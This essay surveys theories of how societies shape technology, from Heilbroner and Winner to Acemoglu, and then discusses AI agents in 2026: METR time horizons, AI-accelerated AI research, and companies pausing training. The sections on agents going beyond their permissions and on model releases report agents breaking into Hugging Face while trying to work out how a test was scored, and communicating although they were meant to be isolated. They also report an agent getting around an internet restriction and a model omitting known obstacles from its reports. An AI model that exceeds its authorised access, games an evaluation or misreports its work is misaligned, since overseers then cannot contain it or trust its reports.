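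Heilbroner also argued that each technology requires a particular kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and keep their own hours, while a steam-powered mill needed its workers in one place at set times. He called this "soft determinism" because it leaves much open. The Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries, so he thought a society with steam mills would have industrial managers but not necessarily capitalists. He accepted that some societies encourage invention more than others, that rewards influence which fields advance, and that labour-saving machines spread faster where labour is expensive. He thought determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period, in which markets spread new machines almost automatically and governments had few means of guiding them.

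Marx's own example is doubtful. The sociologist MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, who found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills because they could charge tenants to use their water mills. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated the townspeople's hand mills and paved a floor with the stones. The lords chose the technology that suited them, but they did so for a technical reason, since a fee is much easier to collect at one large mill than in every kitchen. This fits Heilbroner's softer version quite well.

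### How users settled the design of the bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that technologies seem to develop in a straight line only in hindsight. Histories of the bicycle usually traced a line from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low, chain-driven "safety" bicycle. In the 1880s, however, manufacturers offered many rival designs at once. Lawson's Bicyclette, an early chain-driven model that the histories treat as an important step, failed commercially, while some of the modified high-wheelers that the same histories dismiss as oddities did sell.

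Pinch and Bijker explained which designs survived by looking at what each group of people wanted from a bicycle. The penny-farthing suited "young men of means and nerve", who rode for sport. Women were expected to use tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told one young lady that riding a bicycle might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. By 1890 manufacturers were exhibiting many safety bicycles for women.

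John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sports cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly and impractical. They changed their minds when it proved faster, and *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, says that the tyre won acceptance as an answer to "the need for speed". By 1898 people took the low frame and air tyres for granted. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, designers stop changing a product when the groups that matter accept that it works for them, whether or not it objectively works.

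This goes a little too far. Cyclists decided that speed mattered more than looks, but air tyres were faster whatever cyclists thought of them. The theory also has trouble with unequal power, and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether it deals adequately with conflict between groups. Cyclists could refuse to buy a bad bicycle, but handloom weavers could not stop the power loom by refusing to buy one.

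### Winner on machines and authority

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that a design can settle a political dispute and that some technologies work only under a particular kind of authority.

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose factory in Chicago made harvesting machines, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for its foundry. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could operate them, which let him get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years.

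Winner's most famous example is less secure. Robert Moses, who built parks and roads around New York, put about 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, Winner says Moses wanted to keep out buses, and with them many of the poor and Black people who might have visited his park at Jones Beach. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges replied that the rules already barred buses from the parkways and that buses could reach the beach by other roads. The historian Thomas Campanella later found that the bridges on one of Moses's parkways were about a foot lower than on similar roads nearby, which makes the motive more plausible. The ban would have kept buses off the parkways whatever the height of the bridges, but a later government could lift a ban more easily than rebuild 200 bridges.

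A design can also shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though together they produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner cites two researchers who concluded that its developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Government policy mattered too, because growers adopted the machine quickly after Congress ended a guest-worker programme that had supplied many of their Mexican pickers.

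Winner's best example of a technology that requires a certain kind of authority is the atomic bomb, which any government, democratic or not, has to keep under a strict chain of command. Other examples are more debatable. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if its workers owned it, because everyone had to keep pace with the steam engine. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that railways required a hierarchy of managers. Winner left open whether workers could run such systems themselves.

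Winner also asked whether authority inside an industry would spread to the society around it. He feared that if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, the risk of theft would justify wiretaps, informers and searches of ordinary citizens. France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors since 1987. It guards the material closely and keeps much about its transport secret, but French citizens have not lost their civil liberties as a result. Winner seems to have been right about control within the industry but too pessimistic about its effect on everyone else.

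### Easy to change early, easy to understand late

Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. The historian Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, explained why this freedom might shrink. He studied technologies as systems that include companies, laws and customers as well as machines. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures and technical possibilities together determine how a system develops. As the system grows, it gains what Hughes called "technological momentum", which The Society Pages describes as growing resistance to change as companies invest in factories and people in careers.

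Japan still has two electricity frequencies because of the generators two utilities bought in the 1890s. A Tokyo utility bought German generators that produced current at 50 cycles per second, while one in Osaka bought American generators that produced it at 60. Either standard would have worked for the whole country, but each region then built power stations and bought equipment to match its own. When the 2011 tsunami shut down power stations in eastern Japan, the west had electricity to spare, but the converters between the two systems could carry only about as much as one large reactor produces, and Tokyo had rolling blackouts. Japan has since built more converters.

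David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for instance, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a great deal about the dust that cars raised from unpaved roads. Nobody then could have foreseen suburbs that were hard to live in without a car. Collingridge recommended technologies whose effects are cheap to monitor and whose mistakes are cheap to reverse, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He thought that large plants with long construction times did badly on both counts.

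The dilemma is real, but it doesn't always hold. Doctors warned a US government conference in 1925 that leaded petrol could slowly poison the public, and companies sold it for another half-century. The obstacle was the companies' interest in selling it, not a lack of foresight. Late change is also possible. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, when nearly every car used it, and Germany closed working nuclear reactors, though at a high cost.

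### Who does the choosing?

Frey believes that how far a society chooses the outcome depends on who holds political power. For most of history, he argues, rulers blocked technologies that replaced workers because they feared unrest, and craft guilds encouraged them to. Britain was different, according to his explanation as reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review, because the government sided with manufacturers to gain an economic advantage over other countries.

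The gig mill fits this account well. England banned it in 1551, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809, when the wool manufacturers who wanted the machine had more influence than the men it replaced. A few years later the government sent troops against Luddites who were attacking gig mills.

Rulers seem to have cared about their income and safety in general, and replacing workers threatened these only some of the time. Printing replaced scribes in Europe, yet rulers mostly left it alone for fifty years. Ottoman printing would be a better example of rulers blocking a technology that replaced workers, but the evidence that sultans banned it is weak. Governments that restricted nuclear power were worried about accidents, not coal miners' jobs. Feudal lords even forced tenants to use water mills, which saved labour, when the tenants did not want them.

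The Stanford reviewer accuses Frey of technological determinism. Although Frey's book is about power, he uses politics mainly to explain whether a society allows a machine to be used. Once the machine is in use, he often treats its effects on workers as determined by the machine itself.

Acemoglu and Johnson think people have more influence over what kind of technology they get. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that powerful people choose a direction for technology based on their vision of what it is for, and persuade others to follow. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal without locks and then convinced investors that he could do the same in Panama. The terrain and disease made his plan disastrous. About 20,000 workers died, and the company collapsed in 1889.

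A bad vision for technology can last a long time if the people it harms have no say, so Acemoglu and Johnson put their hopes in organised pressure from unions, voters and campaigners. In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, they say that Britain needed democracy and legal trade unions to change the direction of its technology during the Industrial Revolution.

The dates do not fit this claim very well. Most working men in British towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871, but wages had been rising steadily since the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that well-paid new jobs appeared when the railways expanded in that decade. Political reform may have helped keep wages rising, but it came too late to have started the rise. Pressure from workers can also lead to technology that harms them, as when a strike by mule spinners led employers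 to order a self-acting mule.

Their theory works better for some American cases. Federal loans and farmers' cooperatives brought power lines to farms that private utilities had ignored. The Air Force's priorities and funding favoured numerical control over a cheaper system that relied on machinists. In both cases, those who paid for development strongly influenced which version spread.

### Can governments steer technology on purpose?

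Acemoglu and colleagues think a vision also drives AI companies. Many of these companies have made it their highest goal to build machines that surpass people at everything, and a company that expects such machines within a few years has little reason to build tools for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe several ways in which the market may favour automation. An employer in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it, even if a tool that helped workers would raise output more. AI companies have learned to sell automation to large firms, and start-ups build what those companies might want to buy. Workers may not want to spend time learning a new tool. Some of these are not strictly market failures, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that competitors should eventually supply any profitable tool that the big companies neglect. Their case is therefore strongest where dominant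 firms can keep competitors out.

They propose nine kinds of policy. The main ones are:

- Use public money in health care and education. American governments pay for 43% of health spending and 92% of school spending, so they could buy AI tools that help nurses and teachers do more.
- Tax labour and machinery equally. Suppose a firm could do a task with $100 of labour or $110 of machinery. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of machinery, the firm pays $125 or $115.50, so it automates a task that people could do more cheaply.
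- Enforce competition law, so that start-ups do not have to build what the dominant companies want.
- Give workers and artists more control over AI systems trained on their work. At present, employees may unknowingly train a system that replaces them.
- Loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with better tools can do some of a doctor's work.

The remaining proposals would bring more AI experts into government, fund research on collaboration between people and AI, award prizes for good designs and give workers a say in how employers use AI. The licensing proposal does not fit well with the others. It would let newcomers compete with experts, which may be good policy, but Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call the effect of such changes on workers ambiguous.

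*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nobody can plan a technology's effects on jobs. Those effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses, which know their own needs better than officials do. Satellite navigation, for example, replaced map-reading but also made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. A government that designed technology around existing jobs might prevent new ones from appearing. The reply also repeats Gans's complaint that the proposal does not identify a clear market failure. The paper would limit the government's role to education and training, keeping markets competitive and strengthening safety nets.

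Electronic health records provide some evidence for both sides. In 2009 Congress passed a law that paid hospitals to adopt them and penalised those that did not. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly all of them in less than a decade, which is strong evidence that governments can speed up the adoption of a technology. But the records did not have the effect on work that the government wanted. Many doctors found that the new systems added hours of typing, and hospitals often could not exchange records with each other.

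Uncertainty about which jobs will appear is a good argument against subsidising a particular tool in the expectation that it will create a certain kind of work. It is a much weaker argument against competition policy or taxing labour and machinery equally, since neither requires such a prediction. The American Enterprise Institute itself supports competitive markets. Governments also cannot avoid influencing the direction of technology, because they already tax labour and machinery differently and buy so much health care.

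The reply is also less cautious about its own forecast. It says that if AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, it will make workers more productive and higher wages "will eventually follow". In Britain, higher wages may have taken about half a century to follow, by which time many handloom weavers had died.

### Technologies that societies declined

In principle, steering a technology is harder than refusing it, because a government that refuses does not have to choose between designs. The research group AI Impacts has studied cases, including nuclear power, vaccine challenge trials and geoengineering, in which people held back from a technology despite strong reasons to use it.

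In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect the volunteers deliberately, so they need far fewer people and less time. Tens of thousands of people offered to join Covid-19 challenge trials in 2020. Many ethicists and regulators were reluctant to infect healthy people with a disease that had no reliable cure, and vaccine companies did not use challenge trials. The first Covid-19 challenge study, which did not test a vaccine, began in London in March 2021, after mass vaccination had started.

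It is hard to know how much harm this caution did. A vaccine that arrived even a month earlier could have saved a great many lives. But researchers needed months to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and Covid-19 was so common that ordinary trials gave results quickly. Pfizer's large trial began in July 2020 and had clear results by November. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people.

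Geoengineering is a clearer case of restraint. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. This would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. The effects on rainfall are uncertain, and temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly stopped. Researchers at Harvard planned to test equipment on a balloon over Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish space agency's contractor called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The restraint may not last, since the start-up Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

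In these cases, society had a strong incentive to proceed, but whoever had to act had a weaker one. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and take the blame for any drought that followed. A company that infected a volunteer who then died would face lawsuits and bad publicity. Opponents could also contest specific decisions about ethics approval, launch sites and reactor licences. Hand spinners had neither advantage, because thousands of separate buyers were choosing a cheap machine that paid for itself.

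Restraint is harder still when rivals might gain from going ahead. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons and did not want cheaper weapons of mass destruction to spread. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

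## Where systems that act with little direction depart from earlier cases

A government can refuse geoengineering partly because no aircraft will spray particles until somebody sends it up. Most earlier technologies waited for people in this way. The cases from printing to computers share a broader pattern, which comes down to four claims:

1. People set the goal and the steps. A programmer wrote every rule that a payroll computer followed.
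2. People took up the new tasks, such as setting type, connecting telephone calls and writing software.
3. People invented the next version. Engineers used computers to design better chips, but the engineers decided what to try.
4. Institutions had years to respond. Parliament created factory inspectors 64 years after Arkwright patented the water frame.

All four claims have exceptions. Fire spreads by itself once somebody lights it, and hand spinners got little help even though Parliament had time to act. AI agents depart from the first claim by definition, because they choose their own steps. The evidence on how far they depart from it, and on whether they depart from the other three, is mostly from 2026 and uneven in quality.

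### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

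P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

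Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6. On that curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. This is only a rough indication, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which it would need many more very short tasks to measure. But an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day may still need someone to check almost everything it does.

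In May 2026 METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, and METR (2026) reports having timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months.

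METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

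A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions and answers that software can check. The November update added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

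Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with records of real research inside AI companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is good evidence that the chart does not measure ordinary work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the success rate down.

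Agents can therefore choose the steps in some tasks that would take a person hours or days, but they do so unreliably, and they do worst when nobody can easily check the answer. People still supply the goal and, in most of these tests, set the limits the agent should work within.

### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was not part of the test. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

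Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access.

In the Hugging Face case, people set the goal, which was to do well on a test, but the agents departed from the earlier pattern by pursuing it through steps that nobody had authorised. This was arguably an ordinary engineering failure, since OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly, and better barriers would probably help. But unlike a fire, a capable agent can try many routes past a barrier and use whichever one works, so anyone who builds the barrier has to anticipate routes that the agent might find first.

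These incidents are less informative about everyday use. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into systems, so breaking into the wrong one is a smaller departure from its instructions than it would be for an office assistant. But the incidents do show that telling agents to stay within certain limits is not yet enough to keep them there.

### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

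Evidence does not yet show that AI has reduced total employment, and so far people have usually taken up the new work that technology created. Esposito and Zhang cite two estimates for the computer era. One is that job titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% of American work in 2000. The other is that new work made up only 4.4% of employment that year, which is still about six million people.

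People got such work because machines could not do it at first. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen if machines could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates two kinds:

- Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the economy cannot get more of it, output stops growing. Producing energy is an example.
- Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Much of the arts and hospitality may belong here.

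As computing power becomes abundant, it pays to automate all of the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work. In the long run, output depends on computing power and labour in a very simple way:

Y = A × (C + aL)

C is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, a is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker adds as much to output as the computing power that could replace them, so the wage is aA. Labour's share of income is aL/(C + aL).

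Suppose there are 100 workers and each unit of computing power can do the work of one. With 100 units, labour's share of income is 50%. With 900 units it is 10%, and with 9,900 it is 1%. Workers earn the same wage in all three cases, but almost all of the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers. If everyone stopped working in the third case, output would fall by only 1%, which explains Restrepo's title.

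New tasks raise labour's share of income in Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier model, but not here, because a machine can do any new task that matters for growth as soon as it appears.

The result depends on the assumption that computing power can replace people in everything customers pay for. Some customers may still want a person, for instance in a theatre, church or hospital. If people always spent 20% of their income on such services, and all of it went to the workers who provided them, labour's share of income could never fall below 20%. Nobody knows how strong this preference would be if the machine were much cheaper and just as good. People still watch human chess players even though computers can beat them, but few insist on a human telephone operator.

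Restrepo's model describes the conditions under which people would no longer be needed for new tasks, but those conditions do not hold yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. So far, people have done most of the new tasks AI has created, such as testing agents and investigating what they did, though they increasingly use AI to do them.

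### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

AI could lead more of the research without making progress faster, so Anthropic also tracks the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the company's threshold as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems help build better AI systems.) In August Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling and did not believe its models had reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from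 the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal test scores and interviewing staff. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main estimate, as given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the models' scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

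METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures:

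- The index uses tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR thinks it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.
- Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only computing power for training.
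- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because the staff put little thought into their answers, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

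In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in 4.4 hours of their own time as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This is direct evidence, not based on people's own estimates, that a better model can speed up some AI research, but it comes from a small pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

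OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code to run finished models. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. By October the company's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half of one such day earlier in the year. Nobody can follow that many steps closely, so the problem Bainbridge described with operators who only watch recurs.

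AI can also speed up research without making progress keep accelerating by itself. For that, each generation of models must increase the speed of research by more than the amount of research needed for the next generation grows. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build and each new generation needs 50% more research than the last. If each generation makes researchers 30% faster than the one before, the next takes 13.8 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3) and progress slows down. If each generation doubles their speed, the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes less than 7, and the time continues to shrink.

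In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI research had not reached that point. METR's November report does not overturn this, because one doubling at one company cannot show whether the next will come sooner. The report did persuade some people that the point is closer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

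### Eleven weeks between models

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted some of its hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

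The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not.

Development has continued since then. OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the second pause began, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model is the first it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but also found the new model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, so it now has more investors who would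 lose money if it stopped.

The pauses are evidence that people can still stop these systems. But the companies decided when to pause and resume, and no public institution had to approve either decision. A factory owner in 1834, by contrast, could not dismiss the inspectors once he thought his mill was safe.

Outside checks also take about as long as releasing a new model. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate Anthropic, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. This makes Collingridge's dilemma harder, because a regulator that waits to understand one model may be ready to act only when the next has replaced it. The redactions add to the delay. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports demands that at least the US Congress should see METR's full report. It also quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who is very worried that humanity could lose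 control of its future within three to twelve months. He did not have the redacted evidence either, and the published figures do not support such a precise forecast.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, is more confident about institutions. He points out that earlier upheavals, including printing, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, all became governable in time. He suggests five tests of whether AI is different:

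- Do simple trends still predict what models can do?
- Do systems improve themselves without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- Do labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or are they overwhelmed within months?

On most of these tests, the evidence from late 2026 still favours continuity. Capabilities have roughly followed their trends, people still oversee the research, and employment has not collapsed. The third test is the least reassuring, because incidents continued after the companies had investigated the first ones. His historical argument is also weaker than it looks. Printing took decades to govern, and nuclear weapons have been governable for only about eighty years. The fact that societies adapted over decades is little evidence that they could adapt in one year.

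### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They expect people to have decades to adapt. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject technological determinism.

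Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better models, developing useful products and adopting those products. A model can improve in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption tends to be slower for more dangerous uses because regulators and insurers demand evidence. Firms also have reasons to avoid systems they cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They recommend established methods, such as giving each system no more access than it needs, over attempts to make a model safe in every situation.

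Much of the evidence supports them. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individual workers have, agents do much worse on real work than on tests, and speeding up one task has often produced much smaller gains in finished products. Commenting on METR's update in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America. He added that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

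Their argument depends on customers and regulators being slow, but these groups have little influence over what happens inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a test, so no hospital or insurer had a chance to object to them. AI researchers can also adopt new models faster than anyone else, because the people who build a model can start using it the same day. If AI causes serious trouble, it may do so before wider adoption begins.

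Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments could regulate an AI company like any other organisation. They could require it to restrict what its agents can access, report incidents and let inspectors in, as they do with nuclear plants. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that research needs experiments, which take time however quickly an agent writes the code. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on governments acting, and by late 2026 the United States had mostly relied on voluntary promises.

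### Animals, employees and corporations

People have long depended on helpers that choose their own steps. A sheepdog decides which way to run, and an employee decides how to win over a customer. In *The New Breed* (2021), the robotics researcher Kate Darling argues that animals are a better model than people for how to live with robots. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are artificial agents, and that people handed many decisions to them centuries ago.

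Acting without step-by-step direction is therefore not new in itself. The comparison looks different once copying, speed and legal responsibility come in:

| | Copying | Speed | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working animal | Breeding and training take months or years | Slow enough to watch | Usually the owner or keeper |
| Employee | Not possible | About the same as a supervisor's | The employee, and often the employer |
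| Corporation | Grows by hiring people | Often slower than a person | The corporation, and sometimes its directors |
| AI agent | Thousands can run at once | Often several times faster than a person | Probably the company behind it, but courts have decided few cases |

The corporation is the most worrying precedent. Merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. By 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal and had its own army. Letters between London and Calcutta took about six months each way, so the company's directors often learned of a war long after it had started. Parliament first tried to regulate the company's rule in 1773 but did not take India from it until 1858.

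Even so, the company could do nothing without people. Its soldiers could mutiny, its clerks could inform Parliament, and each new province needed more officials. An AI company can start another thousand agents without persuading anyone to serve. Many may also share the same faults if they run on the same model. Agents do not always act alike, and about 500 of the 1,200 in July did not join the attack, but such differences are not a reliable safeguard.

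The law on older helpers, such as animals and employees, is more encouraging. English courts have long held a dog's keeper responsible for a bite if the keeper knew the dog was dangerous. By that standard, an AI company that has published reports on its agents' break-ins could hardly claim not to know that they might do it again. Employers are also responsible for most harm that employees do in the course of their work. In an 1834 case about a cart that knocked a man down, an English judge said that an employer is not liable when a servant goes off "on a frolic of his own", but the injured person could still sue the servant.

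That exception would work badly for AI agents. An agent has no money and no fear of prison, so if the company behind it were not responsible, nobody would be. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The case is minor, but it points towards treating an agent's actions as the company's own even when the company did not intend them.

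### Harari's agents and tools

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks these comparisons miss what is new. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that AI is an agent and not a tool because it is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A printing press could not choose which books to print, and an atomic bomb could not choose a target.

One of Harari's main examples is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company's software recommended posts that kept people on the site, and many of those posts stirred up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's massacres. He stresses that no one at Facebook told the software to promote hatred.

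Some researchers still see AI as an extension of the human mind. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) compare it to writing, which let people store more than they could remember. But they concede that writing only preserves thoughts, while AI can produce new ones, which is close to Harari's point. They offer little evidence that people will stay in charge of the thinking.

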